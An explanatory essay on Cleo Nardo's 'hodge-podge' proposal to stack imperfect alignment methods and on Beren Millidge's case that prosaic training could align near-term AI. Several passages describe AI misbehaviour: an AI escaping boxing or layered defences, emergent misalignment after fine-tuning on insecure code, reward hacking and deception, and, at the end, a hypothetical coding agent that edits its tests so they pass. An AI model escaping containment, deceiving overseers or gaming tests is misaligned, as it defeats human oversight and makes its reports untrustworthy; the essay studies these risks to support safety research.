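# "Towards Hodge-podge Alignment" and Beren Millidge's path to prosaic alignment

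## The post, its author and Millidge's part in it

Cleo Nardo published *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment* on 19 December 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much AI safety research first appears, and on its more specialised sister site, the Alignment Forum. The post asks whether people could make advanced AI safe by applying many imperfect safety methods to one system, if no single method is good enough. Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, did not help write the post but commented on it. He agreed with the strategy for the AI systems of the near future but doubted that it would contain a far more powerful one. He made his larger claim, that ordinary machine-learning methods could align near-term AI, in a separate piece in July 2023.

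Nardo's claim is about how many methods to use, and Millidge's 2023 claim is about how hard alignment is, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. Nardo suggested that safety may come only from combining many partial methods. Millidge thought that training methods much like those of the time had a good chance of aligning near-term systems. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who also commented on the post, objected that most proposed methods fail on the same hard problems.

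Nardo offered the idea as a hypothesis to explore. It came out of a few days' thought about what the field could do with more than 6,000 full-time researchers and software developers, and Nardo called the result a first draft. Nardo asked what researchers should do if the only way to bring the probability of catastrophe below 90% is to apply every half-finished method to the system.

### Nardo and Millidge

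Nardo's other writing also deals with AI systems that do not behave as their makers hoped. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)*, published in March 2023, discusses strange behaviour in language models and takes its name from the villainous double of the video-game character Luigi. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a later post by another writer, summarises the claim that training a language model to have a desirable property makes it easier to draw the exact opposite out of the chatbot. If that is right, a safety method can create a new weakness, which matters to anyone who plans to combine many methods.

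In June 2025 Nardo wrote about bargaining with AI systems in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*. A company might want to promise a misaligned AI a later reward for behaving safely now, but an AI cannot sign a contract. Under Nardo's scheme, which grew out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil, the company would instead sign contracts with people the AI trusts, and those people would promise to spend the money as the AI asks. Surveys of alignment research from November 2023 and December 2024 both link to the 2022 post, *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment*.

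Millidge came to alignment from neuroscience. When he joined Oxford as a postdoc, the MRC Brain Network Dynamics Unit's *A warm welcome to Beren* described his goal as merging machine learning and neuroscience to understand how intelligence works in brains and eventually in machines. His CV lists him as Head of Research at Conjecture, a for-profit alignment company in London, from September 2022 to May 2023, so he held that job when Nardo's post appeared. He managed four full-time researchers and two interns there, mostly on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. In May 2023 he helped found Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, and in July he left to start Zyphra, an AI company, where he is chief scientist. He blogs as Beren and comments on LessWrong as beren, from an account whose profile links to the blog.

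In a short comment on Nardo's post, Millidge said he expected success in practice to look like several alignment methods strapped onto one system in parallel, an idea he had written about before. But he thought the approach would apply only to "near-term proto-AGI systems". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) He thought layering would fail against a system that had repeatedly improved itself until it became a true superintelligence. He therefore saw the task as stopping near-term systems from reaching that point uncontrolled, and he hoped layered methods would help substantially. He liked the formal mathematics Nardo proposed for describing combinations of methods as an aid to thought, but was sceptical of using it to prove a system safe.

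Nardo and Millidge more likely arrived at compatible views separately, but the dates also allow for the post having changed Millidge's mind about how hard alignment is. In July 2023 he wrote that he had moved strongly, over the preceding six months, towards thinking that alignment of systems like current language models was "fairly straightforward", which puts the change after December 2022. He did not credit Nardo's post, though, and he had been leaning this way for a while. In a footnote to *Alignment needs empirical evidence*, published in August 2022, he had already raised the possibility that people will solve alignment mainly by practical methods, refined on weaker models, and only afterwards develop a theory of why they work. He called himself more optimistic than most that this could succeed.

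### Alignment, training and the word "prosaic"

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team, defined alignment in an interview, Filan and Christiano (2021), as "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". He called this intent alignment. Under this definition, a system that tries to help but makes mistakes is aligned but incompetent, while a very capable system that pursues something else is misaligned, however well it does on tests. The hard part is getting the right behaviour to carry over to situations that training did not cover.

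Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict a vast body of text piece by piece, and nobody labels any of the text as good or bad conduct. Millidge once asked on LessWrong when "training" had become "pretraining". He concluded from the replies that language researchers had used the word since at least 2017 for general training before any specialised task, and that the success of the GPT models between 2020 and 2022 then spread it through the rest of machine learning.

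Later stages shape how the model uses what it has learned. Reinforcement learning (RL) gives the model's behaviour a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is easy to specify for a game but not for a helpful and honest answer, so developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. This procedure rewards whatever the raters approve of, which can differ from what is true or safe.

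The balance between these stages has shifted since 2022. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, although using more computing power for pretraining still helps. This shift is relevant to Millidge's 2023 argument that pretraining supplies the human concepts and later training has to pick out the right ones.

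Christiano had described prosaic AGI in November 2016 as a system that would replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Developers would build it using the kinds of learning methods they already had, with far more computing power. Prosaic alignment is the work of making such a system safe. The term does not imply that this work is easy, and Christiano thought that nobody had a method ready to use. Reinforcement learning could optimise something concrete and measurable, such as a company's profit, but no one knew how to use it to train a system to carry out human wishes.

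He wanted researchers to work on the problem anyway. He put the chance that people would build AGI this way at more than 10%, and the work could start at once because researchers already knew roughly what the system would look like. Even strong evidence that prosaic alignment was impossible would be useful, because people would then know they had to coordinate to avoid building such systems. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), already thought prosaic alignment was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence.

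Millidge uses the idea more narrowly and more hopefully than Christiano, who worried about superhuman systems. In 2023, Millidge was confident about near-term systems that do not suddenly change their structure by improving themselves.

### The division of 2022

By 2022 this had become an argument about method. Some researchers wanted a principled solution before anyone built AGI. They reasoned that nobody could safely experiment on such a system once it existed, so people had to work out the answer in advance, mostly by argument and theory. Others thought that existing models, though weak, offered the best evidence available.

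Millidge was firmly on the second side. In *Alignment needs empirical evidence* he argued that pure reasoning goes wrong for two reasons. First, an argument can continue validly in many ways at each step, and the possibilities grow exponentially, so nobody can search them all. Second, premises are rarely certain, so errors build up until an observation corrects them. He wrote that fields without a steady supply of data tend to split into schools that each follow a founder and debate for decades without settling anything.

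His main historical example was the steam engine. Newcomen built his in 1712 and Watt greatly improved the design in 1764, but a theory of why the engines worked began to emerge only with Carnot in the early nineteenth century. Millidge saw a problem with his example, since a fifty-year wait for a theory of superintelligence would probably be fatal. To get evidence faster, he proposed that researchers deliberately produce deception and other misaligned behaviour in models too weak to do harm, then learn to measure it.

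The history is good evidence that theorists need data, but much weaker evidence that data from weak models will be enough, which is what the other side questioned. Millidge granted that the lessons might not carry over. In that case he would fall back on boxing, which means confining an AGI long enough to study it. If boxing also failed, he wrote, he would share the pessimism of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI theorist who has long argued that alignment is likely to fail.

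He was not alone. Ajeya Cotra, who researches the risk of AI takeover, thought that the vast majority of the technical work still needed to reduce that risk was empirical. According to slides from an autumn 2022 lecture at Princeton University, the field had recently moved from experimenting mainly on toy systems to experimenting mainly on language models.

Nardo's post raises a separate question from this dispute, which is whether alignment has a single solution. Nardo thought that people in technical AI safety commonly expected it to. On this view, if friendly aliens who had solved alignment sent a radio message, it would name a particular method. This was Nardo's impression of the field and not a survey, but at least one commenter, DragonGod, thought the hodge-podge hypothesis was probably false because alignment would probably turn out to have a simple solution. Someone who expects a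 simple solution can look for it by experiment, and someone who combines twenty methods can try to prove theorems about the result. Nardo wanted both theory and experiments.

### Combining methods and diversifying research

Nardo wrote that almost everyone in the field already favoured research diversification, which means exploring many research programmes at once. The usual reason is that nobody can tell beforehand which one will succeed. If one does, developers use its method and can ignore the others.

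Hodge-podge alignment puts the products of many research programmes into the same system. If twenty research groups each find a method that stops some dangerous behaviour but misses the rest, all twenty have failed as separate bets in a portfolio. In Nardo's view, the methods might still be enough when combined, provided that they miss different things and can run together without making the system useless. A diversified portfolio does not need to meet these demanding conditions. The two ideas are separate enough that DragonGod could doubt that a hodge-podge was necessary and still want people to study it as one more bet.

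Engineers have an older name, defence in depth, for the principle of using several protections so that safety survives the failure of some of them. Another commenter, Vaniver, thought this phrase caught the right spirit better than "hodge-podge" did. Combining miscellaneous parts is not enough to make them work. Vaniver's point was that no single defence deserves so much trust that people would go without the others.

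The standard picture of this is the Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes in it and an accident gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. Counting the slices is therefore of little use unless you also know where the holes are. Suppose that two filters each miss one dangerous request in ten. If their misses are independent, one request in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same requests, the second filter adds nothing and one in ten still gets through.

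AI developers have since taken up defence in depth under that name. Bengio (2025), in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, described them as combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring after release. In an example from Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests and also filters its inputs and outputs. Nardo's proposal goes further into the system, combining barriers around the AI with changes to how it chooses its actions and to what its training rewards. Nardo also asks researchers to work out which of these methods fit together.

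## Nardo's case for combining many partial methods

Nobody had yet written code for many of the field's ideas. Nardo wanted the 6,000 new researchers and developers in the post's opening question to turn each idea into a reusable part, then build and test combinations.

DragonGod doubted that safety would require such combinations and advised Nardo to drop that hypothesis from the case. In DragonGod's view, some safety work is meant to give an AI the right goals, and some is meant to limit the damage if the goals are wrong. Combining methods could help limit the damage whether or not someone later finds a simple way to get the goals right.

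### Four methods in one system

Nardo illustrates the idea with four primitives:

- Boxing runs the AI on a computer with no network connection and lets it communicate with a person only through a narrow channel.
- Quantilization changes how the AI chooses. It picks at random from the highest-scoring few per cent of actions, where a maximiser would take the single best.
- Impact regularisation penalises actions that greatly change the environment.
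- Interpretability, in a version Nardo names after the researcher Chris Olah, converts a neural network into a smaller diagram of its computations, with labels that people can understand.

When these methods are combined, the AI can act only by sending plain-text messages of one kilobyte, roughly a thousand characters. It scores each possible message on the best available measure of human values, adjusted by the impact penalty, and picks at random from the top 1%. People inspect the simplified diagrams of its networks during training, evaluation and deployment.

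Nardo suspected that combining the four methods would be safer than using any one of them alone, but was not sure that it would work. People already know how to build a safe AI that is useless, so the combination has to offer a better trade-off between safety and competence than its parts do. Nardo left open whether it does.

### What the 1% cut does

Jay Bailey, another commenter, was puzzled by quantilization. People avoid maximising because they suspect the top-scoring action is dangerous, so why use a method that might still return it?

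Suppose the AI has 10,000 possible actions. Nardo's code takes 1% of that number, rounds down and adds one, which leaves 101 actions. It is meant to draw one of these with equal probability. The quantilizer would then take the best-ranked action about 1% of the time, whereas a maximiser would take it every time.

Bailey was right that it can happen, and Nardo agreed. Nardo replied that the chance is one divided by the number of actions in the top slice, which is tiny when the AI has an enormous number of actions to choose from. That is the chance of picking any one action, but other actions in the slice may also be harmful. If 50 of the 101 actions are harmful, the AI does harm about half the time, and a longer list does not help if the harmful share stays the same. Nardo was also unsure whether researchers had defined the method this way for safety or to simplify the mathematics.

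Jessica Taylor's original work on quantilizers offers a better answer. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% has at most 100 times the expected harm of the base distribution, because cutting away the other 99% multiplies the probability of any remaining action by at most 100. If people choosing normally would cause a disaster in one decision in a million, the quantilizer would do so in at most one in 10,000.

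Nardo's code has no base distribution and treats every action on the list as equally likely, so the bound only compares the AI with a random pick from the whole list. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 actions are disastrous and they also have the 100 highest scores. The random pick would be disastrous 1% of the time and the quantilizer's pick 99% of the time, which is within the bound. Lacking a base distribution also makes the AI less competent. If every string of a thousand characters counted as an action, almost all of the top 1% would be gibberish. The method needs a good model of what people normally do to be either safe or useful.

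Even with such a model, the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how much better an action can be than its score suggests, as Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Without that limit, people's normal behaviour might look harmless on average because rare, unmeasured benefits offset serious harms, and the quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits.

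Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the real aim was to travel without falling over. Quantilizers did better on the real aim than maximisers in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the robot task, and only at the strictest cut of 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. These experiments were small, but they suggest that much of the safety comes from copying people and that the extra competence is not assured.

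Repetition is also a problem. If the best-ranked action in the example is catastrophic and the AI draws from the same 101 actions each time, the chance that it has taken that action passes 50% after 70 draws. MIRI noted that Taylor's quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Chris Leong raised a similar doubt about Nardo's whole strategy, arguing that a system that runs for long enough in varied enough circumstances may be almost certain to fail in some rare way.

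One possible repair is to remove the very top of the ranking, which Altair (2023) asked about in *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* One reply said that this works if most of the danger lies in freak cases, say at the 99.99th percentile, and an action at the 99th percentile is good enough for the job. The designer then has to know roughly where the danger lies.

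### From a list of methods to a deployed system

Nardo's plan has five stages: list the primitives, classify them, enumerate the assemblages they allow, study those assemblages, and deploy one if it is good enough.

Nardo knew of eight overviews of alignment research but no complete list of the methods it had produced. Nardo's model for such a list was cryptography, where engineers build complicated systems from well-established basic algorithms. If each algorithm meets its specification, engineers can use those specifications to reason about the whole system. They can also replace a broken algorithm with another that meets the same specification.

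To make alignment methods interchangeable in this way, researchers would record each primitive's type signature, documentation and implementation. The type signature specifies what kind of object the primitive takes in and what kind it returns. Impact regularisation takes in a reward function and returns another reward function, while quantilization takes in a ranking of actions and returns one action. A designer who wants to join them therefore needs an intermediate step that uses the reward function to rank the actions. The documentation lists the properties the primitive should have, in a formal language or plain English. The implementation is Python code that hopefully has those properties.

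Nardo's quantilization function shows why documentation and implementation need separate checks. The description is clear enough, but the printed code calls Python's random.sample function without specifying how many items to draw, so it would stop with an error. That is easy to fix, but some methods may be too vague to program at all. Nardo wanted researchers to reformulate those methods until they could be programmed. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization*, last edited by Mateusz Bagiński in December 2024, describes a quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

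Once researchers know the type signatures, a computer can enumerate the possible assemblages. A wiring diagram shows which outputs feed which inputs, and it allows a connection only where their types match. Nardo borrows the mathematics from category theory, which studies how things compose. Nardo represents each primitive as a "polymorphic lens", which describes what a system outputs in each internal state and how its inputs change that state. Nardo calls unconnected primitives a "formless heap", which the diagram turns into a design. Some sets of primitives cannot be connected at all, while others allow infinitely many designs because a primitive can appear more than once.

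Nardo says the study stage is the hard one. An assemblage counts as reliable if it meets three conditions. Researchers must be confident in an argument that the promises of the parts imply the promises of the whole. They must also have significant experimental evidence, from toy models for instance, that the code fulfills those promises. Finally, every smaller assemblage inside it must be reliable too. Twenty primitives have more than a million subsets, so even if the types rule out most of them, studying the rest could take a great deal of work.

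A system is reliable if it behaves as its documentation describes, even if the documented guarantees are modest. An assemblage is adequate, and ready to deploy, if it is reliable and its documentation includes "everything goes well". Nardo imagined engineers starting with a competent but unsafe AI and adding primitives until it was safe, or starting with a safe but useless one and removing primitives until it was competent. Nardo compared this to operators adding and removing control rods in a nuclear power station.

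The analogy with cryptography is weakest here. A typical promise about an encryption method is that someone without the key, with realistic computing power, cannot tell which of two messages was encrypted much more often than by guessing. This specifies an opponent, the opponent's resources and what counts as a break, so mathematicians can try to derive it from simpler assumptions and attackers can try to refute it. "Everything goes well" specifies none of these. To derive it from Taylor's bound, researchers would have to know that the measured cost includes everything people care about and that ordinary human actions very rarely lead to disaster. A primitive's documentation does not supply these facts about human values and the world. Narrower promises, such as "the AI can send nothing except through the text channel", are much closer to cryptographic ones. Nardo's method seems better suited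 to establishing these narrower promises than to showing that they lead to a good outcome.

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, still strongly supported the formal side. He wanted alignment components to have dependent types, which can include conditions on values as well as the kind of object. He also pointed Nardo to work by Karvonen and Broadbent on the secure composition of cryptographic primitives. He was less excited about Swiss cheese security, but he saw assemblages as a necessary step towards stronger guarantees. That gives even someone who expects little from stacking imperfect layers a reason to study composition. Millidge, by contrast, doubted that types could express the properties that safety needs.

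### The eight reasons

Most of Nardo's eight reasons for the agenda concern uncertainty about which method works, layered protection, or how easily people could divide the work. Two others, expanded options and universality, concern the range of designs the agenda covers, and the last, synergy, is mostly a hope.

If researchers are confident that at least one of their 20 best methods works but don't know which, using all 20 would include the right one. Nardo expected to be in this position because the field had not converged on a method and AGI would arrive soon. This argument from uncertainty is reasonable, but it also assumes that the other 19 methods do not disable the one that works.

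Nardo also argues that assemblages expand the available options, since a single method counts as an assemblage with one part. More options cannot make the best one worse, but they can make it harder to identify. A team that uses an imperfect test to choose among a million designs may pick one that scores well only because of the test's flaws, the same problem that arises when a maximiser optimises a flawed score. Nardo's related claim of "universality" is that "assemblage" captures what people mean, in the broadest sense, by a potential solution to alignment. This is closer to a definition than a reason, because if the word covers every solution, it gives no grounds for expecting the solution to have many parts.

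Nardo argues for layered protection on the grounds that intelligence is messy in both humans and AI systems, and that many layers are often the best way to secure messy things, as with aeroplane safety and internet firewalls. Even if all 20 methods are unreliable, one of them may stop any given failure. The argument has merit, but it depends on the methods failing in different cases, an assumption Wentworth disputed. It is also in tension with the study stage, where an assemblage passes only if all its parts are reliable. The two are compatible if the documentation specifies only partial success, for example that a filter catches nine dangerous messages in ten. Researchers would then have to measure these rates and find out how the failures of different parts are related.

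Nardo suggests that 20 methods that all fail alone might work together through some unforeseen synergy. He is not confident of this, and argues that synergy sometimes occurs and "we might be lucky". Dalcy, another commenter, saw a conflict between this hope and the rest of the plan, in which type signatures and documentation are supposed to make combinations predictable. If the descriptions are precise enough to do that, there should be no surprises. If they are looser, there may be bad surprises that a misaligned AI could exploit.

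The case for foreseeable synergy is stronger. DragonGod expected quantilization and impact regularisation to help each other, and the earlier example shows how they could. Suppose again that the 100 highest-scoring actions are all disastrous. If an impact penalty pushes 90 of them out of the top 101 and harmless actions replace them, the chance of disaster falls from 99% to about 10%. Taylor's bound still applies, because it holds for any ranking of the AI's actions.

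The practical reasons are the easiest to accept. Different people can document and implement different primitives independently, and the work needs more software engineers and fewer mathematicians than other agendas. Early progress also seems likely because many ideas haven't been implemented yet. The commenter kyleherndon, a software engineer, welcomed the plan because engineers without advanced mathematics could contribute to it. Dalcy thought it would also suit automation. However, these advantages don't make the resulting system more likely to be safe, and proving things about whole assemblages would still require mathematicians.

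### Whether a combination keeps the guarantees of its parts

Much of the case rests on an assumption, which DragonGod stated as a conjecture, that a well-constructed assemblage has all the safety guarantees of each of its components, and possibly more. If this is true, adding a method can make the system more expensive or less competent, but never less safe.

Nardo offered a formal version of the related idea that an assemblage is safer than its primitives. It uses DragonGod's definitions: one assemblage weakly dominates another if it has all the other's guarantees, and strongly dominates it if it also has at least one more. D∘(A⊗p) denotes the assemblage A joined to the primitive p by the wiring diagram D. Nardo's claim is that, for any two assemblages A₁ and A₂, if D∘(A₁⊗p) strongly dominates A₁, then D∘(A₂⊗p) weakly dominates A₂. In other words, if joining a primitive to one assemblage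 adds guarantees and removes none, joining it to any other assemblage in the same way also removes none.

Nardo immediately suggested where this might fail. Many interpretability tools let a person learn about the AI's internal state, and many correction tools let a person change it. Each tool might be helpful when only people can use it, but an AI that gained access to both could inspect and modify itself, which its designers did not want it to be able to do.

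Combined methods can also fail without any scheming by the AI. Suppose another component requests 100 suggestions from the quantilizer with 10,000 actions and keeps the highest-ranked. Both parts work as documented, yet the best-ranked action, which the quantilizer alone would choose 1% of the time, is now chosen about 63% of the time. A random pick would choose it about 6,300 times less often, whereas Taylor's bound allows only a factor of 100. The bound still holds for each suggestion, but not for the action the AI finally takes.

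DragonGod did not define "well constructed" and could answer that such an assemblage does not qualify. But if the term means only that the guarantees survive, the conjecture is true by definition and is no use to designers. A useful version would have to specify which connections preserve which guarantees, and the formal work that davidad supported could help with this.

DragonGod's definitions favour a minimal assemblage, in which every part adds to the guarantees. Nardo preferred the largest adequate one. In Nardo's view, designs with too few parts are too unsafe and designs with too many are too incompetent, and people should deploy one from the top of the acceptable range between them. That makes sense if extra parts only add safety, but if they can also reduce it, the largest design may not be the safest.

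### Who would pay for twenty layers

Jon Garcia thought the plan might work "for a little while", but doubted that companies would adopt it, because developers competing on power and efficiency would be reluctant to add 20 layers of safety methods to their models. He expected that someone would have to convince them that leaving out the safeguards would hurt them even without a catastrophe, through lost profits, bad publicity or unhappy customers.

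This problem is called the alignment tax, and Nardo had several replies to it. Nardo was more optimistic than most of the field that the leading developers would recognise the difficulty and coordinate, and thought that careful leaders slowed by the tax would still stay ahead of careless rivals. Nardo also suggested that an assemblage might be cheaper to run than its primitives separately, and noted that companies already routinely combine cryptographic methods. DragonGod built on that last point, suggesting that ready-made safety components would be easier to fit to existing systems than a design built from scratch, and that organisations could buy them as a service.

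Cheap, modular parts would help adoption. But Nardo also suspected that competence would generally fall as the number of primitives rose, which is the drawback that worried Garcia. Customers don't expect encryption to make a product less capable. The optimism about coordination is a forecast of how companies will behave, which the design of an assemblage can do little to change.

### Nardo's later work

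Nardo offered to explore the agenda further if enough readers thought it worthwhile, starting with an accessible summary of David Jaz Myers's book on categorical systems theory. After davidad's encouragement, Nardo said the summary would probably follow, but neither the summary nor a library of primitives seems to have appeared.

The closest later work is *Game Theory without Argmax*, a sequence Nardo began in November 2023. It develops a mathematical framework for modelling agents and their interactions without assuming that they maximise anything, and applies it to AI safety. Like the post, it deals with formal models of dynamic systems and alternatives to maximising, but it does not carry out the five stages.

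In short notes written up to early 2025, Nardo turned to other subjects, including the welfare of AI systems. In one note, Nardo returned to interpretability and suggested that it could prevent scheming without ever catching any, because an AI that knew people could detect scheming would be less likely to attempt it. If so, an interpretability tool's contribution to an assemblage depends partly on the AI's beliefs about the tool, which a type signature does not record.

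## Millidge's case that current methods could align near-term AI

Millidge had been arguing for experiments, and sounding fairly hopeful about them, for nearly a year before he called alignment straightforward. His August 2022 essay on empirical evidence uses natural selection as an example, a more striking one than the steam engine. The theory follows from a few facts that any farmer could have checked: offspring inherit traits, some animals leave more offspring than others, and traits affect how many. Yet nobody worked it out until Darwin and Wallace. Millidge took this to show that people are bad at reasoning their way to new conclusions, even easy ones. But the example also weakens his case for experiments, since the evidence had been available for thousands of years and people lacked only the theory.

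If lessons from weak models didn't carry over and boxing also failed, he saw one remaining option, though it was unlikely to work. Researchers would have to derive a theory of intelligence from machine learning and a theory of human values from neuroscience and psychology, then combine them correctly on the first try. He doubted that things were this bad, because models were improving smoothly with scale, at diminishing returns, and human values might be something that learning systems tend to arrive at naturally. He gave that last idea one sentence in a footnote in 2022, but a version of it became the core of his 2023 argument.

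### Stacked defences and the trouble with types

Millidge told Nardo that he had written before about applying several methods to one system. He most likely meant *Probabilities multiply in our favour for AGI containment* (2022), a short post from the same month as the essay. The post starts from a simple model in which an AI must get past N independent defences. If it beats each one with probability p, it escapes with probability pᴺ. When p is 80%, ten defences reduce the chance of escape to 11%, and twenty reduce it to about 1%.

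He called this model overly rosy. A smarter adversary is better at beating every defence, so the failures aren't independent. Against a superintelligence, he expected the correlations to be close to 1. He still thought each layer would have some chance of holding, because a boxed AI can't know what defences surround it and probably gets only one attempt before people shut it down. In a gloomier comment to Nardo four months later, he left out this qualification.

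Millidge worried less about an AI breaking out immediately than about a team wrongly convincing itself that its AI was safe. Developers test an AI, find it unsafe, adjust it and test again until it passes. Suppose the tests catch an unsafe version 95% of the time, and the team tries 20 versions, all of them unsafe. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes and the team deploys it.

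Millidge made a fuller case in *The solution to alignment is many not one* (February 2023), two months after Nardo's post. He wanted developers to combine methods that give an AI good goals with limits on its capabilities and barriers around it. Capability limits, such as quantilization or a cap on computing power, also strengthen the other protections, because a weaker optimiser is worse at defeating them. He would judge a method by how much safety it adds for the resources it requires, how much its failures overlap with those of other methods, and whether it covers their weaknesses. A method with a known failure case can still be worth using if something else keeps the AI out of that case.

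This is close to Nardo's strategy without the mathematics. Millidge doubted that types could be used to prove safety, because a type checker can confirm that a function returns a whole number but not that the number is below 9,000. He thought alignment needed guarantees of the second kind. Two commenters corrected him. DragonGod suggested defining a new type that allows only numbers below 9,000, and epistemic meristem pointed out that dependent types, used in the proof languages Coq, Agda and Lean, can easily enforce such bounds. With dependent types, the checker accepts a program only if it comes with a proof that the bound holds.

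The example was wrong, but the worry behind it still holds. A dependent type could guarantee that an AI's impact score stays below 9,000, but not that the score measures harm. Someone would also still have to prove things about a neural network with billions of learned parameters. Millidge put the objection better in a footnote to *The solution to alignment is many not one*, where he noted that provably secure code can't stop an attacker who gets at the hardware or tricks an employee. DragonGod also suggested, more modestly, that some primitives might have properties relevant to safety, which seems right for something like a text-only channel.

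### From human text to human values

Millidge's July 2023 argument describes a single training route, which could succeed on its own or serve as one part of an assemblage.

Millidge's route to alignment starts with pretraining. He expected near-term AGI to be a very large network first trained to predict text, images and other data, much as language models are. He called this training myopic, meaning that the model gets credit for each prediction separately and gains nothing by making one worse to influence a later one. He thought this made a model unlikely to develop hidden goals during pretraining, though he admitted in a footnote that ideally people would be sure of it.

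To predict what people write, a model has to represent what they are writing about, including kindness and harm. Millidge relied on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that different learners of the same world arrive at similar concepts. If it holds, the model's concept of kindness should match the human one even in unfamiliar situations, and should improve as models and datasets grow. Pretraining would then produce a capable, goalless "mirror" of human concepts.

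RL then builds on these concepts, which is why Millidge thought the problem had become much easier. A designer doesn't have to define kindness in code, because the reward can refer to a concept the model already has. Developers could find the concept inside the network and amplify it, have a model criticise answers against written principles, or collect human ratings. Ratings are noisy, but Millidge expected training to favour simple explanations of them, and "be kind" is a simple explanation for a model that already has the concept. At best, he wrote, people might only need to train a model to follow instructions and then ask it for alignment.

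He cited the brain as evidence, because its cortex seems to learn mostly by prediction while much smaller reward systems steer it. Prediction also gives a learner far more information than reward does, so he thought this approach was the easiest way to build AGI as well as a safe one.

The step from ratings to kindness is the weakest in the argument. A model trained on nearly everything written will also have a concept of what human raters approve of. That concept fits the ratings at least as well as kindness does, and better wherever the raters make mistakes. Simplicity alone doesn't determine which concept training will strengthen.

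Millidge acknowledged that his case assumes that the concepts are reliable and that RL can pick out the right ones without overfitting or exploiting loopholes in the reward. It also assumes that AGI will resemble the large networks of 2023, with no sudden change of structure through self-improvement. He ended with seven open questions. One is how closely a model's picture of human values matches actual human values in unusual situations. Four are about training: how a model comes to hold values at all, how to stop optimisation from warping them, how to prevent reward hacking and the loss of human control, and how to keep the model from becoming deceptive. The other two are which values to install and how to stop them drifting.

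The four questions about training cover much of what pessimists mean by the alignment problem. When Millidge called alignment "fairly straightforward", he was betting that ordinary research had a good chance of answering questions like these within ten years.

### Judging well and acting well

The claim about concepts has held up better than the claim about RL. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, including compliance with their developers' specifications. Millidge's argument implies this trend, although the post presents it as an intuition and adds that the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes.

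Stranger evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025), which fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The code was the same in both cases, so the model apparently learned something about the intent behind it.

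Commenting as beren, Millidge saw some hope in such results. If one or a few internal directions can turn a model towards evil in general, then its concept of good and evil may be fairly compact, and training it to be good in many respects might likewise make it good more generally. He called this "emergent alignment". He later clarified that such a direction represents how good something is, while the model's other weights have to supply the concept of goodness itself. Qureshi, introducing a 2026 interview with Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, makes a similar point about "persona vectors". Researchers can use these internal representations to strengthen or weaken a trait such as maliciousness without learning everything the model understands by "evil".

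OpenAI has since found something like emergent alignment. Its researchers used RL to reward traits such as admitting uncertainty and staying open to correction. This improved results on more than 80% of the benchmarks outside the training distribution, compared with a baseline that used the same computing power. Rewarding good behaviour only in health conversations also reduced reward hacking and deception elsewhere, and models trained for good traits were harder to corrupt with hostile prompts or harmful fine-tuning. This is probably the best evidence for Millidge's claim that RL can build on concepts the model already has, though the 80% figure doesn't measure how large the improvements were.

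Millidge had made a broader claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Pessimists often argue that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations while its good behaviour won't. He thought the reverse was more likely, because judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. He had five reasons:

- The reward model in RLHF is often a small addition to the main model, and it works well without much training effort.
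- A judge that is unsure can assume the worst, whereas an agent that is unsure has to explore.
- Checking a proof is easier than finding one.
- People are much better at criticising outcomes than at achieving them.
- Children know what they want long before they can get it.

These are decent reasons to expect an AI to understand human values, but none of them shows that it will act on that understanding. Most of the replies on LessWrong and elsewhere made some version of this point. One critic noted that after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, the model loses its good behaviour but remains capable. Another argued that a reward model scores only outputs, so it can't detect an AI that behaves well for the wrong reasons. Millidge had conceded part of this in the essay. He didn't fully understand how to instil values in the part of an agent that learns directly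 from reward, and he accepted that a powerful agent optimising against a weaker reward model could find the reward model's mistakes.

Some evidence also suggests that reward models pick up the wrong concept. Researchers tested them on 69 kinds of shift between training and test data and found that, by default, they favoured personas that resemble internet text and didn't learn to judge whether an answer followed instructions. Methods that drew on the models' internal representations did better but still often failed. These were older models, but the result goes against Millidge's hope that simplicity would lead training to the intended concept.

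In his later comments, Millidge contrasts most real tasks with chess, where the rules determine who won. Without such rules, developers train against human judgements or a model that imitates them, and some answers will score well on the model but not satisfy a person. He thinks human time is too expensive for people to label everything. He was more optimistic in 2023, when he attributed most RL failures to a lack of capacity, either to achieve the goal or to understand it.

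A model can understand that an action is wrong and still take it. Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. The agent may learn to edit the tests, yet still say, if asked, that this is cheating. Such an agent understands what cheating is, but its reward depended only on whether the tests passed.

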